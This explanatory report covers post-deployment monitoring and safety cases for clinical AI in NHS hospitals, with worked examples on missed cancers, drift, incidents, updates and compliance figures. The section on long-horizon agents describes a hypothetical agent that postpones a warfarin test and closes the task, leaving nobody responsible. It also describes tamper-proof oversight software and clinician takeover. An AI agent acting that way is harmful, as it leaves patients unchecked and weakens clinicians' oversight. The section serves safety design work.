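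If the hospital sets the alarm at 88 points, four misses in a row would trigger it, as would five within 27 cancers or six within 50. The chart would detect a doubling of the miss rate from 3% to 6% after about 170 cancers on average, or eight to nine months. It would detect a jump to 15% in about two months, whereas someone using the fixed test might not look at the total until month 13. Part of this speed comes from accepting more false alarms. If the miss rate stayed at 3%, the chart would raise a false alarm about every seven years, compared with about every 20 years if the hospital kept repeating the fixed test. That seems a good trade if the hospital responds to an alarm by reviewing a few dozen cases.

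Slides that the tool was never meant to read use up some of the permitted misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the model fails on all unsuitable inputs, because nobody can test a representative sample of them. If a model fails on a share p of suitable inputs, and a share q of all inputs are unsuitable, the overall failure rate is at most p(1 − q) + q. Suppose the hospital allows the tool to miss 3% of cancers, and 1% of its cancers are on slides too blurred for the tool. The tool must then miss no more than about 2% of the rest. The share of blurred slides is therefore a useful indicator, and staff can measure it without waiting for a diagnosis.

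Kläs and colleagues illustrate their method with a stop-sign detector for cars. A developer could show with 99.99% confidence that the detector misses no more than 0.2% of signs by testing it on 100,000 images and finding fewer than 149 misses. One hundred thousand is almost twice the number of prostate cancers diagnosed in the UK each year, so no hospital could support such a strong claim with its own cases.

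### The radiologists' guidance

NHS imaging departments have had national advice on monitoring since March 2026, when the Royal College of Radiologists published *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. It covers radiology and oncology, so a pathology laboratory would have to adapt it.

The college tells departments to list their AI tools and software versions, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act when something goes wrong. The list has been a legal requirement since October 2024 for software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The college groups monitoring under "people, process and product". Departments should check whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. One named person should be responsible for monitoring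 and report regularly to the clinical director.

The Royal College of Radiologists leaves sample sizes and thresholds to each department. In its one illustration, disagreement between the AI and radiologists about suspected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) rises from 3% to 8% of cases over two consecutive audits, which could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. Whether that response is justified depends on the size of the audits. A rise from 3 to 8 disagreements in audits of 100 cases each could easily be chance, but a rise from 15 to 40 in audits of 500 cases each almost certainly would not be.

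The guidance mentions safety cases only briefly. It advises departments to ask the supplier for its clinical safety case report or a summary of its hazard log, and to use the DCB0160 process when issues arise. A department could follow this advice without reading its own safety argument and would still measure accuracy, delays and disagreements. This somewhat weakens the claim that hospitals need a safety case to monitor AI. The safety case is more useful for the less obvious indicators, such as whether pathologists wait for late results, and for working out which conclusions are in doubt when a measurement changes.

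### When the right answer is late or missing

To count misses, a hospital needs to know the right answer, often called the ground truth. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends comparing AI outputs with pathology results or the patient's eventual outcome if possible, and otherwise with the radiologist's report or later scans. A radiology department can often wait for a biopsy to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. When the AI analyses the biopsy, there is usually no better test to wait for, so the pathologist's report serves as the ground truth. The pathologist may have seen the AI's answer before writing that report.

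Some errors are discovered years later, if at all. A man whose cancer was missed may return with rising blood test results, possibly at a different hospital. Unless the first hospital kept the original AI output and recorded the software version, nobody will be able to tell whether the tool contributed to the error. In the meantime, the college suggests monitoring substitute measures such as turnaround time and the share of images the tool flags as abnormal.

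The most dangerous errors are those the AI and the clinician share. In the more thorough of the college's two sample audits for pneumothorax, staff compare each AI result with the radiology report and review the discrepancies, ideally with an expert deciding which was right. If the AI and the report agree, the case counts as correct, even if both are wrong. The invented prostate cancer example below shows what can go wrong. It assumes that pathologists find every cancer the tool flags, but become less vigilant over time when it flags nothing.

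| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have cancer | 300 | 300 |
| Cancers the tool misses | 9 (3%) | 18 (6%) |
| Cancers the pathologist also misses | 3 | 12 |
| Cancers in the final reports | 297 | 288 |
| Misses that the hospital can see | 6 | 6 |
| Miss rate that the hospital calculates | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The tool has become twice as bad and four times as many patients leave with a wrong result, but the hospital's figure has barely changed. A cumulative sum chart would not help, because it would use the same six visible misses. The Royal College of Radiologists advises that departments may not need to establish the truth in every case to detect a change over time, as long as they always use the same method. That is reasonable if clinicians' behaviour stays the same, but it changes when they start to over-rely on the tool.

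The remedy is to have a second pathologist re-read a random sample of cases that both the tool and the first pathologist called benign, without seeing either result. If 12 cancers were hidden among 600 such cases, a random sample of 100 would have an almost 90% chance of including at least one. Re-reading takes expert time, and most of the slides will be benign, but no indicator based on disagreement can replace it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends similar sampling for tools that report normal X-rays on their own, because there would be no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's.

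A successful tool can also appear less accurate than it is. If software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents the deterioration, the correct warning will look like a false alarm in the data. Retraining the model on such data could make it worse.

### Small groups of patients

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose one in ten of the hospital's cancers comes from a clinic that uses a different stain. At two cancers a month, the hospital would need more than ten years to collect 257 from that clinic. If the tool missed none of the clinic's 24 cancers in the first year, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 12.5% on its miss rate there, four times the assumed rate. Testing many small groups separately also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the hospital should expect one even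 if nothing is wrong.

Pooling data from several hospitals is the obvious solution for groups defined by age or ethnicity. The Royal College of Radiologists considers large studies of this kind mainly a job for manufacturers, with departments contributing through national or multicentre projects, but it recognises that manufacturers may not have complete data on ethnicity or deprivation. Pooling is less useful for a problem with one laboratory's stain, because the other hospitals don't share it. That laboratory would do better to run a set of old slides with known diagnoses through its own staining and scanning process.

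### Input drift is not the same as worse performance

Input drift is a change in the data a model receives, such as a new scanner, a different stain or older patients. Loss of performance means the model gives more wrong answers. Writers often use "drift" for both. For example, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* uses "model drift" for the decline in performance and "data drift" for one of its causes. The distinction matters because a hospital can measure the model's inputs every day but may wait a year or more for enough confirmed diagnoses to measure performance.

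Sometimes the two occur together. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the AI's recall rate tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The AI flagged nearly half of all studies, which was enough to reveal a problem without confirmed diagnoses. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and a new threshold for the AI brought the recall rate back down while keeping sensitivity high. A hospital using the Paige tool couldn't change the threshold, because the manufacturer fixes the model's settings.

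Inputs can also change without much effect on overall accuracy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of medical AI after development. In one of them, Kore and colleagues found clinically meaningful data drift with no obvious fall in overall performance. In another, Schinkel and colleagues monitored a tool whose performance stayed stable while the clinical context changed. A hospital that switched off its AI whenever its inputs changed would often do so unnecessarily.

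The right answers can also change while the images stay the same, as would happen for some slides if pathologists adopted new grading rules. A monitor that checked only the images would not detect this. Different aspects of performance don't always change together, either. In a study by Chi and colleagues, also covered by the review, a model still ranked patients by risk fairly well after its risk estimates had become less accurate. Doctors who use a fixed cut-off, such as treating everyone with a risk above 20%, could then treat too many or too few people.

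It therefore makes sense to check performance early when inputs drift. The safety case can help if it lists the conditions under which its evidence was collected. A laboratory that changes its stain could then look up which claims rest on slides prepared with the old one.

### What hospitals have learned from live monitoring

The Mayo Clinic in the United States is one of the few hospitals to have published its experience. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the clinic's radiology team, set up in 2019, has released 17 of its own algorithms into clinical practice. The team only recently began to concentrate on monitoring them. It tracks how often staff use each algorithm, whether the right images reach it, how those images were taken, technical and algorithmic failures, and user comments.

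Some of the problems, including instability after changes to the rules that route scans to an algorithm, came from the delivery of images rather than from the models. The team changed those rules, fixed technical faults and replaced a model. The delivery problems are a reason to pay attention to the hospital's own connections, as the Paige safety case does. But unlike the Mayo Clinic, most NHS trusts do not build their own algorithms or have the staff to repair them.

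There are few other examples. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026, screened 628 records after removing duplicates, read 153 articles in full and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Only a few of these followed an AI tool in live use. The others tested models in new settings, ran them without showing doctors the results, developed methods of monitoring, or studied how hospitals organise it. Radiology and wealthy countries dominated. None was a trial of whether a monitoring system improves patients' outcomes. The search covered only peer-reviewed articles in English, so it would have missed internal hospital audits and manufacturers' reports, and good monitoring may well be more common than the literature suggests.

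A few studies dealt with these problems. Thomas and colleagues had consultants give a second read and tracked patients who came back, which can reveal errors that comparing the AI with the first report would not. Rohren and colleagues found that false alarms varied with the make of scanner, and recorded one probable case of automation bias. Schinkel and colleagues ran their tool in real time but hid its results from clinicians, so its predictions could not influence the measured outcomes.

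El Arab and colleagues don't describe any of the 18 studies as deriving its measurements from a safety case. The evidence shows that hospitals can detect some problems by monitoring, but not that a safety case helps them do so. Routine monitoring is probably less systematic than the monitoring in these studies. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

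### Safety cases that update themselves

Some safety engineers want to connect measurements directly to the argument. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) introduced this idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, with an example from aviation. In a dynamic safety case, monitoring data can prompt changes to the argument while the system is in use. Later versions attach a confidence score to each claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes one set of monitors to check the assumptions made during design and another to track confidence in each goal of a GSN diagram. New data can strengthen, weaken or reopen a claim.

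Herd and Heinemann show how the scoring might work using subjective logic, a form of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, the belief is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), where the 2 is a constant that normally has that value. If the invented hospital's tool detected all 20 cancers in its first month, the belief would be 0.91 and the uncertainty 0.09. After a year with 233 detected and 7 missed, the belief would be 0.96, the disbelief 0.03 and the uncertainty under 0.01.

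The belief is then almost the same as the detection rate. It doesn't show the hospital whether that rate is good enough, so someone still has to set a threshold. The method's update rule raises confidence in a claim when there are no violations of the threshold and lowers it at once when there is one. Herd and Heinemann chose this over a standard statistical update so that the score would react quickly to danger.

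They demonstrated the method on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator, which can produce thousands of images with known answers. A hospital would have far less data. Suppose it counted any month with three or more misses among 20 cancers as a violation. If the miss rate doubled from 3% to 6%, almost nine months in ten would still have no violation, and each of those months would raise confidence in the claim. A hospital could choose a longer period or a stricter threshold, but it would still be short of cases.

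Dynamic safety cases have hardly been tried in healthcare. Habli and colleagues called for dynamic assurance of clinical AI in 2020, but their example was a sepsis tool that researchers had evaluated only on past records. The Paige argument covers a single point in time and includes no operational data. Even in robotics, where sensors take measurements constantly, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* reports few practical applications. Lee and colleagues list obstacles for AI systems in general, including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards and tools.

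Most hospitals could get much of the benefit without automation. The clinical safety officer could bring the table of indicators to a meeting every three months and mark each claim as supported, in doubt or not yet tested. A laboratory with 20 cancers a month would rarely have enough new evidence to justify more frequent reviews, though an urgent event such as a mismatched record would justify an earlier one.

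## How incidents and software updates reopen the safety case

Some events are too urgent to wait for the next three-monthly review. Suppose the invented hospital, with its 20 prostate cancers a month, started using its AI tool in September 2026. In March 2027, its chart of missed cancers reaches the alarm level of 88 points, because the tool flagged nothing in five of the last 27 patients with cancer. Pathologists found all five cancers themselves. The hospital now has to decide whether its safety argument still holds, and how pathologists should use the tool until it knows.

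### One alarm from start to finish

The lead prostate pathologist first checks that each AI result belongs to the right patient and that each slide contains cancer. The five misses could be due to chance, but this chart rarely gives false alarms, so the hospital takes the alarm seriously.

The hospital should restrict the tool before the full investigation, because finding the cause may take weeks. In this case, it goes back to second reads only rather than switching the tool off. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University in the United States, advises that before a tool goes live, hospitals plan for a pause, including how staff will work without it.

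Pathologists can easily work without AI if they did so until recently, but it is harder if the hospital has since cut posts because the tool saved time. Participants at a February 2026 workshop on AI devices thought that going back to working without AI could be unrealistic once staffing and workflows had changed, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. A hospital in that position should also revisit its rating for late output (H8).

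The investigation finds that four of the five missed slides came from a scanner the laboratory added in January, and that all four are slightly out of focus. If the hospital used the same argument as the Paige team, the claim in doubt is G5, which covers the model's own misses. Raciti and colleagues' study can't settle the doubt because it left out badly scanned slides. Claim G6, on matching results to patients, doesn't depend on focus, so the hospital can leave that claim unchanged.

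Other cancers may remain undetected because the pathologists looked at the same blurred images. Checking for them is more urgent than revising any document. The hospital should rescan and re-read every case since January that included a slide from the new scanner and that both the tool and the pathologist called benign.

The team then adds a control, software that detects blurred slides and sends them back for rescanning before the tool reads them. The team also has to re-rate the risk of a missed cancer (H1). Raising the probability from low to medium makes the risk major in Jia and colleagues' matrix, so the hospital must mitigate it. The team could justify returning to "low" by scanning old cancer slides out of focus and showing that the software catches them. Having a second pathologist read every benign case would also protect patients, but it wouldn't lower this rating, which doesn't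 consider whether clinicians catch errors.

Finally, the clinical safety officer revises the clinical safety case report, including the doubt and its answer, and management decides whether to lift the restriction. Hospitals could divide the authority in several ways, and this is one workable division:

| Step | Who has the authority |
|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Lead prostate pathologist |
| Restrict or suspend use | Lead prostate pathologist or clinical safety officer, without waiting for a meeting |
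| Find the failed claim | Clinical safety officer, with help from the pathology IT manager and the manufacturer |
| Re-read past cases | Clinical lead for pathology |
| Add a control and re-rate the risk | Clinical safety officer, with the pathologists who use the tool |
| Approve the revised report and lift the restriction | Senior management, on the clinical safety officer's advice |
| Report a serious incident to the MHRA | The manufacturer, by law, though hospital staff can also report it |

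It should be easier to stop using a tool than to start again. Joyce and colleagues recommend keeping the people who oversee a tool separate from those who run it, if possible. This matters most when the hospital lifts a restriction, because whoever championed the tool will probably want it back. They also advise hospitals to reassign responsibilities when staff leave, because an alarm could otherwise go to someone who no longer works there.

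### What the manufacturer has to do

The hospital should tell the manufacturer about the alarm on the first day, because other hospitals may use the same scanner. The manufacturer then has its own legal duties under post-market surveillance, which is the collection and use of safety information after a device goes on sale.

Under rules that took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, every manufacturer covered must have a written surveillance plan, according to the guidance in MHRA's *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025). The plan sets out how the manufacturer will gather and analyse real-world data, meet its reporting duties, and link its findings to corrective action. The manufacturer must also seek feedback from users and follow public safety information about competitors' similar devices. It summarises the results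 in periodic reports.

Under the rules, an incident can be a malfunction, any deterioration in performance during intended use, or a wrong result that then supports a clinical decision. An incident is serious if it led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, or could have done so under different circumstances. The five missed cancers harmed nobody, but a pathologist who trusted the tool might have sent a patient home with untreated cancer. The manufacturer would therefore have good reason to treat these misses as serious and report them to the MHRA. The new rules give manufacturers less time to report serious incidents.

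If the manufacturer then warned every hospital to check its scanners, the warning would probably count as a "field safety corrective action", meaning action on devices already in use to reduce a risk of death or serious harm. The manufacturer must tell the MHRA about such action. Before the action starts, the manufacturer should also tell the body that certified the device and, if the manufacturer is based abroad, its UK representative.

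The hospital and the manufacturer need each other's data. A hospital has the final diagnoses but few cases. A manufacturer with 20 customers of this size could collect data on 257 cancers in under three weeks if they all sent their results. But the manufacturer might not notice a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner, and it might never hear about a fault in something the hospital built itself, such as contextual launch.

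The 2025 rules also exempt devices that hospitals make in-house, which have separate MHRA guidance. A hospital that builds its own AI tool may have no outside manufacturer watching for problems, so the hospital's own monitoring matters even more.

### Why incident reports miss AI

The chart gave this hospital a clear signal, but hospitals more often rely on someone noticing a problem and filing an incident report. Joyce and colleagues, who drew on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators, give several reasons why this works badly for AI.

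Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but they usually can't tell that AI was involved in their care. Staff may not know either, if the AI is built into software they already use. Even people who do know may blame the wrong cause. An error that happens every time can look normal. Frequent updates can also change the risks without users noticing.

If a man returned with advanced prostate cancer two years after a clear biopsy, someone would probably report a delayed diagnosis by the pathologist. Nobody would learn that the AI tool had also missed the cancer unless they checked its old result.

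Duke Health, Duke University's health system, has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the two people accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. Complaints that don't involve a safety event, such as one about a confusing display, go into a separate record. Dashboards show leaders how often problems occur with each tool and how serious they are.

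The flag is easy to add and seems worth having, but it works only if the person reporting the event suspects AI was involved. A hospital could avoid relying on that suspicion by automatically attaching the AI result and software version to every incident report about a biopsy that the tool read. Joyce and colleagues base their account on expert discussion and do not measure how many events the flag finds, so its benefit is uncertain.

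### Changes that should reopen the case

A hospital shouldn't wait for harm if it already knows that something in the safety case has changed. These events should each prompt a review:

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The test results describe the model in use | Both versions on the same old slides |
| New scanner or stain | The slides resemble those in the tests | Focus, colour and results on known cancers |
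| New record system | Results reach the right patient | A sample of results against patient records |
| New patient group | The evidence applies to these patients | Whether the tests included enough similar patients |
| New clinical guideline | An error has the same consequences as before | Severity ratings and the way the hospital defines a correct answer |
| New way of working, such as concurrent reads | Pathologists catch the tool's mistakes | Errors that pathologists accept |
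| Incident or alarm | The controls work as described | The claim that the event contradicts |

Most reviews don't need to start from the beginning. A new record system mainly affects the claims about matching and late results, so the hospital can usually keep its evidence on the model's accuracy. A new guideline could make a particular grading error much more harmful without any change to the software, because doctors would now base treatment on that grade.

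A change can be technically small and still dangerous. Participants in the MHRA workshop gave the example of a decimal point that moves on the screen. They also worried about small changes adding up. Suppose a tool detects 97% of cancers and the hospital accepts any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. After six such updates, the tool could detect only 94%, and the miss rate would have doubled from 3% to 6% without any update breaking the rule. The hospital can prevent this by also comparing each version with the one in its original safety case.

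### Which safety case applied on which date

An investigator may need to know years later what the hospital believed when a pathologist read a particular slide. Replacing the old safety case with the new one would destroy that evidence. The hospital should keep every version and a register that links it to the software, the local set-up and the permitted use. For the invented hospital, the register might look like this:

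| Period | Model version | Local set-up | Safety case | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 to 9 January 2027 | 3.1 | Scanner A | 1.0 | Concurrent reads |
| 10 January to 13 March 2027 | 3.1 | Scanners A and B | 1.0 | Concurrent reads |
| 14 March to 1 May 2027 | 3.1 | Scanners A and B | 1.0, with a restriction notice | Second reads only |
| From 2 May 2027 | 3.1 | Scanners A and B, with a focus check | 2.0 | Concurrent reads |

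The second row shows that the hospital connected scanner B in January but kept using a safety case that covered only scanner A. The model version never changed, so a register of software versions alone would not have shown this mistake.

Each AI result also needs a date and a version number, or nobody can match it to the register. Under the MHRA rules, manufacturers of devices other than implants must keep their surveillance documents for at least ten years, and longer if the surveillance period is longer. Hospitals would be sensible to keep their registers and old safety cases for at least as long.

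### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A manufacturer may face a new regulatory assessment each time it wants to improve its model. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid some of these assessments. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) describe such a plan as specifying certain future modifications, how the manufacturer will make and control them, and how it will assess their effects. If the regulator accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a full reassessment.

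DeepX AI, a manufacturer at the MHRA workshop, makes a tool that helps pharmacies assess skin lesions for possible cancer. UK datasets have too few images of darker skin, so the model may perform worse for some patients. A plan could allow DeepX AI to retrain the model on more of these images, as long as its performance stayed within agreed limits and its purpose didn't change.

Participants thought that a plan should not cover a change of intended purpose, a move to a higher risk class, or any change that nobody could monitor adequately. They disagreed about how much regulators should be involved in other changes. A plan may need a fixed set of test cases. The set becomes less representative as the tool's use expands, but changing it makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

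Such plans could make a hospital's work easier, because it would know in advance what might change. It could mark the claims that depend on each permitted change and prepare a local test. Suppose it keeps slides from 300 patients with cancer and runs both versions of the model on them. The old version misses cancer in nine patients and the new one misses it in eight. If the old version had found six of those eight cancers, pathologists would face unfamiliar errors despite the slightly lower total. The hospital should update the pathologists' training before the new version goes live, even though the regulator has approved the change.

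The MHRA supports these plans, but the UK has not yet written them into its device regulations. The National Commission wants regulators to be able to authorise changes in advance, and wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital are each responsible for, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government has accepted the Commission's recommendations. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the next phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA programme that ran the workshop, will focus on post-market surveillance and managing devices throughout their life.

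### Language models that change often

The Paige team could treat its model as fixed. A tool built on a large language model has more parts that can change, including the underlying model, its instructions, its settings and the documents it can consult. Another company often supplies the underlying model and may change it without the hospital noticing.

The MHRA workshop discussed NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to summarise patients' records for clinicians. Participants thought that small changes to the model's instructions could often go into a change control plan, but that replacing the model usually could not. The same record can produce a different summary each time, so a single correct summary is weak evidence. Testers need to repeat the task and count invented facts and important omissions. A second AI model can help check the summaries, but it may miss the same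 errors.

The amount of checking needed after an update is a serious practical obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of summaries leave out something important, a hospital would need to check about 300 summaries and find none that do. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. Few hospitals could do this after every monthly update, so most would have to share test results or ask for fewer updates.

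Hospitals also need the right to refuse or delay an update. In July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA told NHS boards in a joint letter that their contracts for note-taking tools should let them monitor performance and manage changes in function, including when the AI model changes. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), does not prescribe a test for each update. Hospitals may be unable to go back to the previous version if the company behind the underlying model has withdrawn it, so they should check for this before signing the contract.

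### Note-taking tools outside device law

Ambient note-taking tools, or AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published with the letter, a product is not a medical device if the manufacturer intends it only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A product that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is a simple scribe if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

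The decision alarmed some doctors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports critics' concern that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, a supplier previously had to register its scribe as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, to join an NHS supplier list. Registration gave limited reassurance, because manufacturers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance.

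The loss of surveillance seems more important. A Class I manufacturer must maintain a surveillance plan and report serious incidents, but device law places neither duty on a company whose scribe is not a device. Raj Ratwani, a patient safety researcher at MedStar Health in the United States, called the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). If a scribe turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain" and the doctor doesn't notice, the mistake may influence every later clinician who reads the notes.

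Scribes are still health IT, so the hospital needs a deployment safety case under DCB0160, and that safety case may be the main protection after the tool goes live. One entry should cover new features. An update that adds a button for suggested diagnoses may make the product a medical device, so the hospital should keep the button switched off until it has checked the certification and revised its safety case.

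### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can do more than draft notes. The MHRA gives the example of a scribe that saves its notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. Such a scribe is clearly a medical device, and it is difficult to assess one output at a time because each action can affect what happens next.

*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The patient is travelling when a regular blood test is due. An agent, following an approved protocol, postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each action is defensible, but closing the task removes the only reminder, and nobody is responsible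 for the postponed test. The patient could go on taking warfarin without anyone checking that the dose is still safe.

Liu and Liu want the hospital to ask whether clinicians could still notice the problem, stop the agent, work out what happened and correct the patient's care in time. This depends on the patient's physical condition, whether staff and tests are available, and how reliable the information is, though good information can't make up for having no clinician available.

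In this design, the postponed test stays on a list with a deadline and a named owner until someone reviews the result, or cancels the test and records why. Separate software that the agent can't alter checks the list. If the deadline approaches and nobody has confirmed the test, the software stops the agent from postponing it again or changing the dose. The agent can still contact the patient. A clinician takes over only after reviewing what happened and accepting responsibility; clicking on an alert is not enough. The agent regains its full permissions only if a clinician explicitly restores them.

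The hospital would set out these arrangements in a "trajectory safety case", which covers the agent's whole course of action for a patient. It has four parts:

- what the agent may do, and when it must stop or do less;
- a record of its actions and unfinished tasks;
- who supervises it and how they take over;
- evidence from tests and continued monitoring.

Developers would supply evidence for each version of the model, while the hospital would own the safety case and keep it up to date. An ordinary deployment safety case needs review when the software or its setting changes. Here, a change in one patient's condition could be enough reason to withdraw the agent's permission to act, even if the software has not changed.

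Liu and Liu describe the framework as conceptual and have not tested it prospectively. They have not validated any thresholds for restricting an agent, even for warfarin. They propose testing whether their warning signs predict unsafe behaviour better than existing measures, and whether the restrictions reduce that behaviour without overwhelming staff with alerts. The problem itself is credible, because in PatientAgentBench, a benchmark they cite, agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored only 32% to 88% for the quality of their decisions about how urgently patients needed care.

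Staff time may be the hardest constraint. If an agent looks after 500 patients and 2% of them need a clinician's review on a given day, staff have to reconstruct ten patients' histories that day on top of their other work. Liu and Liu argue that a hospital without enough staff for this should add supervisors or let the agent do less, not suppress the safety alerts.

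## Whether NHS organisations in England have the safety cases they are required to hold

No national body collects figures on how many NHS organisations have safety cases for their digital tools. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues asked every NHS trust and integrated care board (the bodies that plan and pay for local health services) in England, and published the first figures in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). They found that a typical organisation held the full set of safety documents for only about a quarter of its digital tools.

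### What 204 organisations reported

The researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations (187 hospital, mental health and community trusts, 42 integrated care boards and ten ambulance trusts) in February and March 2025. They asked each one how many digital health technologies it used, and how many of these had clinical safety case reports under DCB0129 (the manufacturer's) and DCB0160 (the organisation's own). By June, 204 organisations had replied, and the 178 that gave a total reported 14,747 deployments between them.

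A deployment is one product in one organisation, so a records system used in 40 trusts counts as 40 deployments. This is the right count here because each trust needs its own deployment safety case.

A tool counted as fully assured if the organisation held both reports. Oskrochi and colleagues could calculate the share of tools that were fully assured for 147 organisations. The median was 25.6%, and the middle half of organisations ranged from 7.8% to 55.7%. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every tool. One was a trust with 50 tools, but eight were integrated care boards, which typically use only about three. Sixteen organisations had no recorded assessment for any tool.

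The results look worse if one counts tools instead of organisations:

| Reports held | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both (fully assured) | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

Some organisations answered only some of the questions, so the denominators differ and the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

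The fully assured share is lower in the table because organisations with many tools count for more. Suppose one trust has both reports for 5 of its 10 tools, and another has them for 20 of its 200. The average of the two trusts' shares is 30%, but only 12% of the 210 tools are fully assured. The gap between 25.6% and 17.3% suggests that organisations with many tools tend to have both reports for a smaller share of them.

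Only about 22% of deployments had a deployment safety case, counting those with and without the manufacturer's report. A deployment safety case should record hazards like the one the Paige team traced to its own hospital's method of removing patient identities.

### How far to trust the figures

Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance. They counted 5,982 and assumed that the 6,211 deployments whose status was unknown lacked documents at the same rate as the rest. The share without documents could range from 41%, if all 6,211 have them, to 83%, if none do. An organisation that can't say how many safety cases it has probably doesn't have many, so the true share is unlikely to be near 41%.

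The figures cover all digital health technology, from patient records to clerical software, and the study did not count AI tools separately. Hospitals may well have safety cases for a larger share of their AI tools, because most clinical AI is fairly new. One organisation wrote that its clinical safety process began only in 2022 and applied only to new systems and upgrades. But AI sometimes arrives as an extra feature in software that a hospital already uses, and staff may not realise they have anything new to assess.

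A report on file doesn't show that anyone did the work well, and the researchers did not assess quality. They describe safety cases that are barely altered templates, that copy another organisation's analysis, or that nobody updated after the system changed. A tool without a report may still be safe, or the hospital may have assessed it and lost the record. The paper at one point says the 70.1% had no risk assessment, but a count of documents can't show that.

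Organisations also differed in what they counted. Trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 tools, and one organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). The standards apply to any product that provides electronic information for health and social care, but later NHS guidance limits them to tools that affect direct care in real time or close to it. Oskrochi and colleagues think that narrow definitions leave out many tools that lack safety assurance, so the real gap is probably wider. That seems right for a trust that reported three tools, but one that listed over a thousand may have included software that the later guidance excludes, which would make its record look worse than it is.

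Some of the authors could gain from more spending on clinical safety. Youssof Oskrochi is a paid clinical safety officer for digital health companies, and Keith Grimes owns Curistica, a consultancy that sells clinical safety services to such companies and NHS bodies. The paper states that its subject is directly relevant to Curistica's business. Grimes also holds shares in Tortus AI, and Elliott Roy-Highley is medical director of a digital health company. Sam Shah, the fourth author, declared no conflicts. The NHS organisations supplied the raw numbers, so these interests matter more for the authors' interpretation and for recommendations such as training more safety officers than for the data.

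Ben Jeeves, who chairs the Digital Health CSO Council, a body of clinical safety officers, called the results "alarming but not surprising", according to Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

### Old software without a safety case

Part of the gap is "legacy debt", meaning old software that hospitals have used for years and never assessed. In 2024, the CSO Council argued that systems that have run for many years without problems probably carry less clinical risk. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and point to faults that went undiscovered or uncorrected for years. One GP software system's version of QRISK2, which calculates the risk of heart disease and stroke, had errors from 2009 to 2016 that affected at least 260,000 people. A fault in the national breast screening system lasted from 2009 to 2018 and affected 122,000 women.

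These cases show that a long period without reported harm is weak evidence of safety, but not that a safety case would have exposed the faults. A hospital that can't assess everything at once could sensibly start with its new AI tools and the old systems that could do the most damage.

### Too few clinical safety officers

In *Unfit for the future?*, published in August 2026, the same researchers reanalysed the organisations' written comments and added unpublished figures on how much time clinical safety officers have for the work. According to BMJ Group, 163 organisations supplied these figures, and the average was the equivalent of one full-time officer. Trusts averaged 1.3 and integrated care boards 0.4.

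The earlier study found that the average trust used 107 tools. With 1.3 officers, it would have about 82 tools for each full-time post. An officer who works 220 days a year would therefore have less than three days for each tool, including new assessments, updates and incidents.

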